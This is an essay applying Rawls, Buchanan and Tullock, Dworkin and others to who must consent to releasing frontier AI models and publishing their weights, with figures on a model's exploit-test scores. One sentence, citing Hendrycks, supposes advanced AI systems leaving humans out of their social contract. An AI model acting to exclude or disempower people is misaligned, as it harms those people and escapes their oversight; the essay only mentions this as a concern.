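On 23 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface and promised the full weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If someone had found a dangerous ability in the model on 1 November, Moonshot could have shut off access and kept the weights to itself. A week later, it could only have asked people to stop using their copies. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people could run it at home, but many companies and governments could run it.

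Moonshot did take the precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The precaution reduced this ability, but people who downloaded the weights still got a model far better at exploiting software flaws than Kimi K3.

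Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It measured DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, at 85.7% on the same test, slightly above Kimi. If that is right, withholding Kimi's weights would have done little to protect people, who were already exposed to a comparable model. This is a reasonable defence of one release but a poor general rule, because each publication permanently raises the level of what is freely available, and the next developer can cite that level to justify its own release. Parties who judged releases one at a time might approve each one and still end up with freely available capabilities they would have refused to allow.

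The parties therefore need to list publication of weights separately. They might want Rule A for models that a company can withdraw and something stricter for published weights. The New York and Illinois laws impose the same duties in both cases, because they define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both renting out a model and giving away its weights.

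Rule B in effect bans publishing a model's weights for as long as the model counts as frontier AI, because no stage of publication can be reversed once a copy given to ten people can reach everyone. The weights can be published after other models overtake it. The delay would give hospitals and software companies time to use the model through a service and fix the flaws it can find.

### What a veto does

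Behind a full veil, everyone reasons alike, so requiring unanimity makes agreement no harder to reach. The parties still need to know the default, meaning what happens if they do not agree, so that they can compare each rule with it. Rawls's default is general egoism, in which everyone does whatever they think will advance their interests.

The default matters much more once people know who they are. Suppose that Amara owns shares in an AI developer, Ben manages a hospital with old computers, and Chen is a medical researcher who wants a new model but would like someone to test it first. They rank the rules like this:

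| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
| Ben | Rule B | Rule C | Rule A |
| Chen | Rule B | Rule A | Rule C |

A rule needs all three votes to replace the default. If the default is release (Rule A), the developer may go ahead unless Amara, Ben and Chen all agree on another rule. Ben and Chen propose Rule B, but Amara vetoes it, so Rule A stands even though only she likes it best.

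Now suppose the default is to wait, so that nothing comes out until all three agree on terms. Amara wants Rule A, but Ben vetoes it. All three prefer Rule B to waiting, so they adopt it, even though their preferences are the same as they were under the previous default.

But waiting does not always lead to a compromise. If Ben were more frightened and preferred Rule C to Rule B, his veto would keep the model off the market, even though the other two like Rule C least.

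Payments can overcome a veto, but the default still determines who has to pay. Suppose a year's delay would cost Amara $5 million, and immediate release would cost Ben's hospital $3 million in extra security. If the default is to wait, Amara can pay Ben $4 million for his consent, and both gain $1 million. If the default is release, Ben would have to offer her more than $5 million to prevent a $3 million loss, so he won't. The model is released in both cases, but Ben gains $1 million if the default is to wait and loses $3 million if it is release. Matthew the trumpeter had the same kind of advantage over Luke in Braithwaite's example.

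### Why anyone would want unanimity

In *In Defense of Anarchism*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) asked how a state could have authority over people who remain morally autonomous. By authority he meant a right to be obeyed, so a gunman who takes your wallet has power over you but no authority. Wolff thought that only unanimous direct democracy could solve the problem in principle. If every citizen votes on every law, and a law passes only when all of them support it, people obey only laws they have accepted. But one vote against blocks any law, so this works only among people who already agree about almost everything. Wolff found no other solution and became a philosophical anarchist.

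Wolff's voters actually vote, so an imagined agreement would not satisfy him. His argument also applies only to commands. A developer that releases a risky model exposes Ben to danger but does not claim a right to his obedience, so Ben's autonomy as a voter does not protect him from that danger. Someone who cares only about authority will therefore see a problem with Rules B and C, which give people orders, but not with Rule A.

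The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed unanimity in terms of its costs in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose a group has N members, and n of them must agree before the group acts. Each member faces two kinds of expected cost. External costs, E(n), come from decisions that others make against her wishes, and decision costs, D(n), are the time and effort of reaching agreement. A sensible member wants the n that minimizes E(n) + D(n).

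External costs fall as the number of people who must agree (n) rises. They reach zero when everyone must agree (n = N), because each person can then block anything that would hurt her, as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains. Decision costs are lowest when one person decides for everybody, so dictatorship would be the best rule if only these costs mattered, according to *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They climb steeply near unanimity, since anyone whose vote is essential can hold out for a better deal. *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision costs were negligible.

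Nobody bargains in the original position, so decision costs are negligible. Rawls can therefore require unanimity, while a real assembly of any size usually cannot. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock want unanimity mainly for choosing a constitution, when people are unsure how its rules will affect them. Everyone might then agree to let a majority or a regulator make later decisions. The parties could likewise agree unanimously on Rule B and let a testing body pass or fail each model.

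The result that external costs fall to zero under unanimity covers only the costs of what the group does. If release is the default, Ben can veto every law and still lose his patients' records to a hacker. Buchanan and Tullock knew that private action also imposes external costs. In a passage that the blog Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, they compare a factory whose smoke dirties a neighbour's laundry with a tax that the neighbour pays unwillingly for someone else's benefit. Both costs are equally external to the person who bears them.

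### Rae's objection

The political scientist Douglas Rae argued against Buchanan and Tullock that a unanimity rule favours the status quo. It protects people from changes they don't want but does nothing for people who are badly off now and want a change. Rae counted both getting an unwanted change and failing to get a wanted one as losing, and asked which voting rule would make a person least likely to lose if she did not know what she would want.

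If three people are each equally likely to favour or oppose a change from the default, independently of the others, then under majority rule a person loses only when the other two both disagree with her, which has a probability of 1/4. Under unanimity, she never has a change forced on her, but she loses whenever she wants a change and at least one other person does not, which has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Someone behind a veil who only wanted to lose as rarely as possible would therefore choose majority rule.

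But this treats every loss as equally bad. Suppose that having a release forced on you is k times as bad as having one refused. Majority rule then has an expected loss of (k + 1)/8. If waiting is the default and release needs unanimity, the expected loss is 3/8, which is better than majority rule when k is above 2. If release is the default and stopping it needs unanimity, the expected loss is 3k/8, which is better than majority rule only when k is below 1/2. Unanimity can therefore be sensible, but only if it guards against the worse mistake. For most people, publishing the weights of a dangerous model is probably more than twice as bad as a delay. But someone dying of a disease that the model might help to cure could reasonably put k far below 1/2.

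Rae's objection also leaves open what "already exists" means. Before a release, the status quo could be waiting, because the new model does not exist yet, or it could equally be Rule A, because the law already permits the release. Both descriptions are accurate, so the parties need some other reason to choose between them.

### Release or wait

The case for release as the default begins with negative liberty. Most of what people do affects somebody else, and if every such action needed everyone's permission, people could not do ordinary things such as open a bakery. On this view, whoever wants to restrict liberty has to justify the restriction. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) describes a version of this view as individual unanimity, under which any number of people who agree on something may go ahead. A developer and customers who agree to trade may therefore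 do so. The alternative is collective unanimity, under which the whole political body must authorise an action for it to be legitimate. The essay attributes the collective starting point to Buchanan and Tullock and describes it as mistaken, though not absurd.

Waiting can also harm people. A hospital that cannot use a model to find its security weaknesses may suffer an attack that the model would have prevented, and nothing will undo that attack either. If other developers release similar models anyway, one company's delay might achieve very little.

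The weakness of individual unanimity is that it requires agreement only from those who make the deal. Ben bears part of the risk without having agreed to anything. This hardly matters with a bakery, because the neighbours lose little and can complain later. When the possible loss is large, requiring the customers' agreement but not Ben's seems arbitrary.

Waiting also usually leaves the parties free to release the model later, whereas they can't take back weights once they publish them. Developers are best placed to reduce the risk because they know the most about their models. They also have the most to gain from release, so if they need others' consent, they have a reason to test thoroughly and show the results. If release is the default, Ben has to prove the danger, with much less information and probably no access to the model before it comes out.

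The parties can choose different defaults for different kinds of release. The more dangerous a model is, the stronger the argument for waiting to publish its weights seems, because publication can't be undone. Releasing a service is easier to defend if the developer can switch it off. A mistake could still do lasting damage, such as exposing medical records to theft, but the developer could stop it from continuing. The parties should also settle the defaults while they are still behind the veil, when none of them knows whether she will be Amara or Ben.

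Even then, waiting until everyone agrees to stop waiting works better as a default for three people than for several billion. Among billions, someone will object to any release at all, and if that person has a veto, the default becomes Rule C without an end. How much the default blocks therefore depends on who counts as a party.

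## Deciding which people alive now are parties, and what binds those who refuse

Suppose an American company wants to offer a frontier model through an online service open to most of the world, and Congress must choose between Rule A and Rule B. People in the United States, Nigeria and France would use the model, and an attacker could use it against a hospital whose staff had never heard of it. Political philosophers have several tests for who should have a say in such a decision. They devised these tests mainly for borders, taxes and elections, and the tests give conflicting results for most people outside the United States.

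### Members of one society

Rawls admitted only the members of one society to the original position, and he kept this limit in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international relations. He treats the society as closed, meaning that people enter it only by birth and leave only by death. Once its members have settled their own principles, he sets up a second original position, in which each party represents a whole people. A people in his sense has a reasonably just or at least "decent" government and is willing to offer other peoples fair terms. The representatives do not know how large or powerful their people is.

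On this scheme, a user in Lyon is not a party to the American rule. France could be a party to a treaty about AI, and its representative would look after French security and institutions, but the user could not object separately. People under what Rawls calls an outlaw state would have no representative.

A fictional case in Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* shows what is wrong with letting each society decide alone. The US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. It can hold the tests over Nevada, where the fallout will reach only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind will carry it to Mexicans. In a referendum, Americans choose the border. Sweden made a real choice of this kind when it put the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lies within 40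 kilometres of it, and the Danes had hardly any say. A veil of ignorance that hid only people's places within their own society would not have helped the Danes, because the Swedish parties would still have known that they were Swedish.

Several of Rawls's readers wanted a single original position for the whole world, in which nobody knows her nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains that part of their case is that nationality is morally arbitrary, and Rawls had not wanted arbitrary facts to settle how well people live. Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, added that states affect each other too much to count as self-sufficient. He saw no difference between domestic and international politics that would confine the idea of an original contract within national borders. The parties to a worldwide agreement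 could even consider whether there should be states at all, a possibility Rawls raises in a passage quoted in Pogge's *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*.

Beitz was mainly arguing for redistributing wealth between countries, which remains controversial. The case for a worldwide agreement on AI releases can be more modest. It depends only on the fact that a model released in one country can harm people in another, whatever rich countries owe poor ones. But a worldwide agreement makes the choice harder, because parties who might live anywhere must find one rule for all countries, whether or not their hospitals employ security teams.

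### People whom the rule coerces

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a democratic state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. He thinks coercion invades a person's autonomy by subjecting her to another's will, even if she still has plenty of good options, as a slave with a generous master might. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify its border policy to foreigners too. He takes this to mean giving them a real opportunity to take part in making the policy. Citizens may decide alone only if foreigners took part in justifying the citizens' right to do so.

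The usual objection is that democracy means self-government by a particular people, who may decide whom to let in. Abizadeh answers that this takes for granted who the people are. A vote cannot settle who they are, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

The June export controls resembled a border closure. Officials sent the order to Anthropic, but they intended it to take an option away from foreigners, such as a programmer in Lagos whose account stopped working. Abizadeh's test would probably count him as a party.

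Under Rule A, though, if Congress leaves the company alone, no state coerces the hospital manager in Lyon whom the release endangers, so the test gives her no claim to take part. Oddly, the test gives a say to foreigners who would lose access to a model but not to those it might harm. The parties also cannot meet before comparing the rules, because the rule under discussion determines who belongs at the meeting. Abizadeh used the coercion test because it was narrower, and did not reject the broader test, under which everyone affected has a say.

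Some theorists would instead include everyone whom a law binds, which is a broad group. Arrhenius points out that South African law in a sense binds everybody alive, because anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties, and that one has to supplement it with an account of being affected.

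### People whom the rule affects

In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024), the political theorist Robert Goodin explains why electorates are geographical. Neighbours usually deal with each other more often than with distant strangers, over more matters, more deeply and with more certainty, so they have more reason to decide things together. Geography would have been a good guide to who should vote in a country as isolated as Japan was just before Commodore Perry arrived, but it is a poor one now that states and companies affect people all over the world. Goodin would give those people a vote, at least on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. A resident of Lagos could then vote on American rules for AI releases but not on American bus timetables.

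On Arrhenius's more precise definition, a decision affects you if its possible outcomes differ in value for you. He holds that the more you have at stake, the more influence you should have, though that influence need not be a vote. Robert Nozick had objected that when four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that her stake in her own marriage is large enough to give her a veto, while the men may try to persuade her with flowers and poems. He also excludes "nosy" preferences. However much it upsets you that your neighbour reads lewd books, you should have no power over what he reads. Likewise, someone whose only complaint about a model is that strangers enjoy talking to it would have no say in its release.

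A common objection is that nobody can list the affected people before the decision. The political theorist Frederick Whelan thought that the affected would first have to vote on who is affected, which would require an earlier vote, and so on forever. Arrhenius sees no need for a vote, because who is affected depends on the consequences of each option and should be judged from the evidence.

David Miller's version of the objection is that the list of parties depends on which option is chosen. Arrhenius answers with a numerical example that works equally well for AI. Suppose that releasing a model untested is worth 10 to the developer and –10 to a hospital in Lyon, while testing it first is worth 5 to the developer and 0 to the hospital. Miller compares each outcome with how things stood before, so the hospital seems to be affected only if the developer skips the test. But the two options differ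 by 10 for the hospital, whichever is chosen, so it can be on the list from the start.

This answer assumes somebody knows the outcomes. But a model's dangerous uses may be discovered only after its release, and chance partly determines which hospital an attacker picks. Arrhenius suggests adjusting people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, and expects this would leave the vast majority with almost no influence over most decisions.

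Frontier AI may be an exception. If a hospital has a 1% chance of losing 10 units, its expected stake is 0.1, a fiftieth of the developer's stake of 5. But a thousand such hospitals have a combined stake of 100, twenty times the developer's. Real estimates of the probability would also be much less certain than this 1%.

Unanimity doesn't fit well with giving people more influence when they have more at stake, because everyone's veto is equally strong. This isn't a problem behind the veil, where nobody can hold out for better terms and the parties only have to consider that they might be someone with almost nothing to lose. An imagined agreement can therefore include far more people than a real vote could.

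For the American release, the tests give these results:

| | One society | Coerced by the rule | Affected by the choice | Worldwide agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American users | In | In | In | In |
| Americans who never use the model | In | In, if being bound by the law is enough | In, if it could harm or help them | In |
| Users in other countries | Out | In, if losing access counts as coercion | In | In |
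| Non-users in other countries | Out | Out | In, if it could harm or help them | In |
| Children | In, if American | Same as adults in their position | Same as adults in their position | In |

Counting everyone affected as a party fits the problem best, because it includes both the people who would lose access and the people at risk. For a model that anyone can reach online, this gives nearly the same result as a worldwide original position. It leaves out only people with nothing at stake, and adding them would not change the result because they would be indifferent between the rules.

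We don't need to know who distant people are to include them. In *Distant Peoples and Future Generations*, Sterba (1996) argues that we can have obligations to people we can't identify, just as a police officer has to help whoever is in distress and food producers must not harm whoever eats their products. He requires only that we be able to act across the distance, as a developer whose service works in Lagos clearly can.

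These examples support a duty to protect strangers, but they don't show that strangers have agreed to anything. A bakery can keep poison out of its bread even when it has no way of identifying the people who will eat it and so can't get their consent.

### People who cannot bargain

In a lecture published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that global justice cannot rest on a contract for mutual advantage between similarly placed parties. She thinks one should begin with what all human beings require for a "richly human life". Her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) applies the same criticism to the treatment of animals and of people with severe cognitive disabilities. People who make an agreement to gain from each other's cooperation have little reason to include someone who cannot contribute much. Nussbaum thinks contract theorists confuse the people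 who choose the principles with the people the principles are for.

Appointing trustees solves part of this problem. Rawls's parties already act for other people, so a party could act for a small child or for someone who will never speak. Rawls assumed that citizens have normal abilities, but the veil could also hide from a party whether the person it represents has them. The parties would then have to protect, for instance, a care-home resident who cannot use a computer but whose medicine depends on one.

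It is less clear what a trustee should want. Parents can guess what their child will care about later, but a trustee for someone who has never been able to form a view about risk has to rely on a general idea of what is good for people. Trustees with different ideas could choose differently. Someone also has to appoint the trustees and notice when they do the job badly. Even when a trustee agrees to a risk, the person who bears it hasn't accepted it.

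Trustees could also represent animals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, remarks that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. He fears that advanced AI systems could one day leave humans out of their own social contract, just as people leave out animals. Whether today's AI systems should have trustees depends on whether they have any interests to represent, which nobody has established.

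### What an imagined agreement proves to someone who refuses

Children and animals cannot say whether they accept a rule, but most people affected by a release could, and some would refuse. Amara, the shareholder in an AI developer, likes Rule A best and would reject Rule B if asked. Congress might tell her that she would have accepted Rule B behind the veil of ignorance, where she would not have known about her shares.

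Amara has a good answer in Dworkin's objection that an imagined agreement binds nobody. In *The Original Position* (1973), he imagines owning a painting whose value he didn't know on Monday, when he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. Amara could say that she, too, has learned something since.

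Dworkin explains the difference with two kinds of interest. A bet at good odds is in your antecedent interest, even if the horse loses, and a bet on the winner is in your actual interest, even if it was silly when you made it. Behind the veil, people can consider only their antecedent interest. Selling a ticket on a longshot for twice what you paid might make sense before a race, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take the ticket from you at that price when the horse is about to win.

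Dworkin allows imagined agreements a minor use. Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can reasonably tell him, "You would have agreed to this before we started," but this only means that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with a winning hand would object. If the second player could show that abandoning the hand was unfair, his imagined agreement would not count against him.

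Sterba replied that Rawls did not need to claim that every hypothetical agreement is binding. The painting example shows that one such agreement is not binding, but an actual agreement to commit murder isn't binding either, and nobody concludes that no actual agreement is binding. Dworkin would therefore need a further argument to show that the agreement in the original position does not bind us.

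This is right, but it doesn't show that the agreement *does* bind us. Dworkin had also posed a dilemma. If a rule that favours some people's talents or resources is obviously unfair, we can reject it for that reason, without the veil. If it isn't obviously unfair, we need some other reason for keeping people ignorant until they reject it.

A defender of Rawls can answer that the veil helps in the cases in between, where a rule's unfairness is not obvious until people set aside what they know about themselves. But the defender then has to show that what the veil hides is irrelevant. This seems plausible for Amara's shares, because the profit she would make from a release gives Ben's patients no reason to accept the danger. Her case differs from that of a painting's owner, who may properly consider the painting's value when he sells it. Rule B could therefore be fair to Amara even though she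 never agreed to it.

Dworkin does give weight to consent that nobody actually gave in one case, where a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to believe he would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. The man's own wishes at the time support what the doctor does. But the people at risk from a new model can say what they want, and some of them do not want it released.

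### Measures that nobody can opt out of

Public health officials often face this kind of disagreement, since a town cannot add fluoride to the water of only those residents who want it. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, examines when we may treat a whole group as having consented to a measure that some of its members reject. Earlier writers, such as Joel Feinberg, had argued that a measure adopted for the sake of a willing majority is not paternalistic towards the minority. Grill objects that the measure is still forced on the minority. He also distinguishes consent from a majority vote, because doctors need each patient's consent and cannot replace it with a vote among the patients.

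The simplest rule would be that a group consents when a large enough fraction of its members do. Grill notices that some people consent to a restriction only for other people's good, which seems a poor reason to impose it on those others. One could count only the people who consent for their own sake. Suppose the required share is 70%, and a ban on gambling would apply to 24 people:

- 20 addicts want the ban for their own sake.
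- 2 people who hardly ever gamble support it for the addicts' sake.
- 2 people love gambling and oppose it.

The addicts make up 83% of the group, so the group consents. If five more altruistic supporters move in, the addicts' share falls to 69% and the group no longer consents. Adding four opponents instead would lower the share to 71%, and the group would still consent. Adding supporters can therefore overturn the group's consent even when adding nearly as many opponents would not, and Grill rejects the rule.

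Counting heads also ignores how much people gain or lose. Grill imagines a garrison in Sparta where 81% of the warriors mildly favour a ban on lounging in the courtyard, while the other 19% could not bear their training without lounging there. In Athens, 81% are close to despair because they have no courtyard to talk in, and 19% slightly object to building one. The percentages are the same, but only the Athenians could plausibly count as having consented.

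A model release could resemble either garrison. It is like Sparta if the new model is only a slightly better assistant for most people but endangers a minority's hospital, and like Athens if the model would cure a common disease and the objectors have little to lose. Someone has to weigh the gains and losses before treating everybody as having consented.

Weighing can make consent irrelevant. Grill finds that if we count everyone's net gains and losses equally, a group "consents" whenever total gains exceed total losses, no matter who said yes. Other versions of the rule give individual refusals more weight, but he does not settle on one, and he suggests that it may make more sense to justify such measures another way.

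The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes another approach in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starting from a presumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. A strict version of this right would rule out driving, so he allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. I may endanger you by driving, without asking your permission before each trip, because you may do the same to me and we both benefit from using the roads.

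Hansson's condition is more demanding than a comparison of total harms and benefits, because the system has to benefit each person it exposes to risk. Rule B could meet this condition for a hospital that faces some extra danger from attackers but can use the same models to find its own security flaws. The condition would be much harder to meet for a hospital in Lagos if the United States let only American organisations use a model and attackers got hold of it anyway.

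### A fair rule and an accepted risk

Unanimous agreement behind a veil of ignorance could support the claim that a restriction on developers is fair without supporting the claim that the public has accepted whatever risk remains once developers comply.

Whether Rule B is fair to Amara depends on the reasons for it. If the parties would choose it because untested releases put other people at too much risk, Congress can give her that reason, and her refusal doesn't weaken it.

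Whether the public has accepted the remaining risk depends on what people have actually done. Abizadeh makes a similar distinction between justice and democratic legitimacy. A hypothetical justification can show that a law gives everyone's interests proper weight and is therefore just. But if an enlightened autocrat issued the same law, it would still lack democratic legitimacy, because the people who must obey it had no part in making it.

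If a model passes its test under Rule B and attackers later use it to shut down Ben's hospital, the regulator could tell the patients that the rule was fair and the test was careful, but not that they had agreed to the danger. A mountaineer who knowingly accepts the risk of a fall has less to complain about than a passer-by he lands on. Patients whom nobody consulted are like the passer-by, and they may have a good claim to compensation even if nobody broke the rule.

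Even if the parties behind the veil chose Rule B knowing that some risk would remain, their choice shows at most that it is reasonable to impose that risk on people, not that those people chose it.

Rule A has the same problem, since nobody has asked the public to accept the risks of unrestricted release. Only Rule C makes release depend on what people actually think, and even it requires strong public support rather than everyone's consent.

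Opinion polls give some idea of how much support there is. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between two priorities for the government. The survey found that 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

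This is good evidence that most Americans want rules of some kind. It is weaker evidence for Rule B, because the question combined safety with data security and did not mention testing a model before its release. It also does not show whether respondents accept the remaining risk. People can want safety rules without agreeing to the dangers those rules fail to prevent, and the respondents could not have known what the models of 2026 would be able to do.

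Even 80% is far from unanimity, since the 9% who preferred speed represent more than 20 million American adults. A majority can accept a risk for themselves, but not for the people who said no, or for foreigners, whom the poll did not include. Pollsters could ask a better question in more countries, but they cannot poll people who are not yet born, many of whom will have to live with the results of what developers release now.

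## Giving future generations a place among the parties

If a developer publishes a model's weights this year, people in 2100 may still be running copies of it or living with what somebody did with it. Most of those people do not exist yet. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from the parties which generation they belong to, but Rawls saw that this is not enough to treat later people fairly, because the parties would still refuse to save anything for their successors.

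"Saving" here means whatever one generation leaves to the next, including knowledge, skills and working institutions as well as money and machines. Economists in the utilitarian tradition had tried to calculate how much people should save, and some of their answers were very high. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* mentions a model by Kenneth Arrow in which the present generation must save at least two thirds of everything it produces. Rawls wanted a less demanding principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that his principle of just savings requires people to save until their society can support just institutions. After that, they need only maintain those institutions and leave at least as much as they inherited.

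### Why people of one generation would save nothing

Rawls assumes that the parties all live at the same time, though they do not know when. He calls this the "present time of entry" interpretation. If the parties pursue only their own aims, as he also assumes, they would save nothing. Suppose that each generation produces 100 units and can save 20, which grow to 40 by the time the next generation receives them.

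- If earlier people saved, the parties inherit 40. They end up with 120 if they save in their turn and 140 if they don't.
- If earlier people did not save, the parties inherit nothing. They end up with 80 if they save and 100 if they don't.

The parties do not know which case they are in, but in both cases they are 20 units better off if they do not save. Their agreement cannot change what earlier people did, and later people cannot give them anything in return. They therefore agree unanimously to save nothing. If every generation reasons like this, each has 100 units, although every generation after the first would have had 120 if all had saved.

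The veil usually prevents this kind of exploitation, but here the losers all belong to later generations, and the parties know they are not among them. Parties deciding whether developers may publish model weights would likewise have no reason to worry about a danger that will take a hundred years to appear.

### An assembly of all generations

An obvious remedy is to bring everyone who will ever live into the original position. No party would then know whether she was a saver or an inheritor, so each would want a rule fair to both. Rawls refused because he thought this would "stretch fantasy too far". Hubin (1976) argues in *Justice and Future Generations* that the refusal is arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now alive is a fantasy too. Hubin suggests getting the same result by hiding from the parties that they are contemporaries.

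The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that Rawls did not need an assembly of different generations. If the parties do not know their generation and have to choose one rule for every generation, including earlier ones, they would have to be impartial. Partridge, in *Rawls and Posterity*, replies that Rawls also wants principles that real people will keep to. A generation that cheats its successors need not fear punishment, so real people might not follow a rule that looks reasonable behind the veil.

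According to Brandstedt's *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016), the philosophers Brian Barry and Stephen Gardiner both considered the assembly promising. But its membership depends on what it decides, because how much people save affects who is born later. Hubin found a related puzzle in Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. Some later generation may be too poor for any fair division to be possible. If such generations are excluded, the assembly's decision about saving determines who was entitled to take part in making it.

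### Parties who care about their descendants

In 1971 Rawls kept all the parties in the same generation but had each care about some people in the next generation or two. Different parties care about different people, so everyone in the next generation has a party who cares about them. Each generation does the same for the one after it, which is supposed to cover later generations too.

The essay *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* summarizes several objections that the philosopher Jane English, a former student of Rawls, made in 1977. Some people have no children, and some children have nobody who cares about them. Rawls also doesn't say how much the parties care, so we cannot tell what they would agree to. English asked whether they would starve to send their children to college or would give up no more than a better car. Partridge adds that family feeling can favour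 the wrong people, as when a land baron keeps a place like Yellowstone for his own descendants and excludes everyone else's.

Hubin argues that the repair reaches only a generation or two ahead, because parties who care about their children and grandchildren have a reason to save enough for those people and no more. The reply that the grandchildren will care about their own grandchildren, and so on, relies on what people will care about in real life. If the parties may consider that, they can also consider that they will probably love their own children, so Rawls had no need to change their motives.

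Hubin's own version leaves the parties self-interested but lets them know that people in their society generally treat their children's interests as their own. Voting against saving is then the greater risk, because a party who turns out to be a parent would lose more from her children's ruined world than she gained in spending money, while a party who votes for saving and turns out to be childless loses only a little. The parties therefore agree to save, but only for the next generation or two, since few people feel this way about distant descendants.

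A chain of parents might work for wealth, because each generation can add to what it received, but it fails for harms that skip generations. If a factory buries poison in drums that will last 150 years, everyone the owners care about will be dead before the drums leak. Published model weights could pose a similar problem if they became dangerous only once some piece of laboratory equipment was cheap enough for anyone to own.

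Barry objected that, on this approach, "the limits of caring are the limits of justice" (quoted in Brandstedt 2015, *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*). A generation that stopped caring about its children would owe them nothing. Brandstedt also points out in the later article that most people already care a great deal about their children and have caused climate change anyway.

The repair requires Rawls to assume goodwill, which the veil was supposed to make unnecessary. How much the parties save then depends on how much goodwill he assumes.

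### Choosing what earlier people should have done

Rawls later gave up this repair. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the parties again care only about their own aims, but they may choose only a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He credited the idea to English, who had noticed that his theory already assumes that everyone obeys the principles the parties choose, so the parties should assume that earlier generations obeyed them too. In the example with 100 units, the parties then compare only two histories. Either every generation saves and the parties probably have 120, or none does and they have 100.

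The exception is the first generation, which saves without having inherited anything and ends up with 80. Parties who feared being first might still vote against saving. English answered that only the better-off members of each generation should save, and only for the worst-off members of later ones. This avoids taking from the poor to give to the rich unless everyone in an early generation is poorer than everyone who comes later.

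Mogensen finds it unclear how Rawls's new condition works. If the parties had to choose the savings rate they would *most* like their predecessors to have followed, they would choose an extremely high one, because they would like to inherit as much as possible. Rawls also places no such condition on his other principles, so it looks as improvised as the family feeling did. Brandstedt makes a similar complaint and adds that Rawls had assumed full obedience from the start, yet the parties had still refused to save.

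Mogensen proposes changing the parties' theory of rational choice. Rawls's original argument assumes causal decision theory, on which a rational person does whatever will cause the best result. Saving now cannot cause earlier people to have saved, but evidential decision theory recommends the choice that a person would be happiest to learn she was going to make. If every generation reasons in the same way, a party who decides to save has strong evidence that her predecessors did so too. She can expect 120 units, compared with 100 if she decides against saving. Self-interest would then be enough reason to save, with no extra condition. But philosophers disagree about evidential decision theory, and it would be odd if what we owe our successors depended on whether it is correct.

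Rawls's later repair leaves the parties self-interested, but most of the moral content of their agreement now comes from the new condition. Barry, who favoured a condition of this kind, thought it forced Rawls to abandon David Hume's view that justice arises only between people of roughly equal power who can gain from cooperating. The condition also makes the agreement less necessary, because someone who already accepts that we should treat our successors as we would have wanted our predecessors to treat us can apply that rule to AI without imagining any parties.

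### Trustees for people not yet born

The parties could also be trustees, each representing one person without knowing whether that person is alive today or will be born in 2150. Each trustee would then have a reason to protect later people, because her client may be one of them. Rawls came close to this when he described the parties as "deputies for a kind of everlasting moral agent or institution" (quoted in Partridge).

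Trustees for the unborn resemble trustees for small children. Forster (2019), in *Rawlsian Justice*, cites Barry's remark that Rawls treats duties to future people much as he treats adults' duties to children. Forster argues that our duties to people who can give us nothing in return are stronger because those people are also at our mercy.

If trustees represented future generations, Rawls would not need to rely on family feeling or a special condition on savings. He would still have to judge that a person's date of birth, like her class, is no reason to give her less. That judgment seems right, but the parties do not reach it by agreement, because we have to make it before we decide whom they represent. Self-interested agreement can at most produce justice among the people we have already decided to include.

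### Whether future people have rights against us

In *Distant Peoples and Future Generations*, Sterba argues that future people can have rights against us, although it may seem strange to say that we violated someone's rights a hundred years before she existed. Future people cannot claim their rights now, so they need strong advocates among the living, but a right can exist even when it is hard to enforce. It also doesn't matter that they don't exist yet, because if anyone has a right to benefit from the distant effects of our actions, it must be the people who will be there at the time. Sterba therefore takes the rights of future generations to mean that we are under enforceable requirements to benefit them or prevent harm to them.

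Sterba suspects that uncertainty is people's real worry. We might save a resource that our successors have no use for, or waste one that turns out to be essential. He advises using the knowledge we have and assuming that they will need the same basic resources as we do. If this assumption proves wrong, at least nobody can blame us for it.

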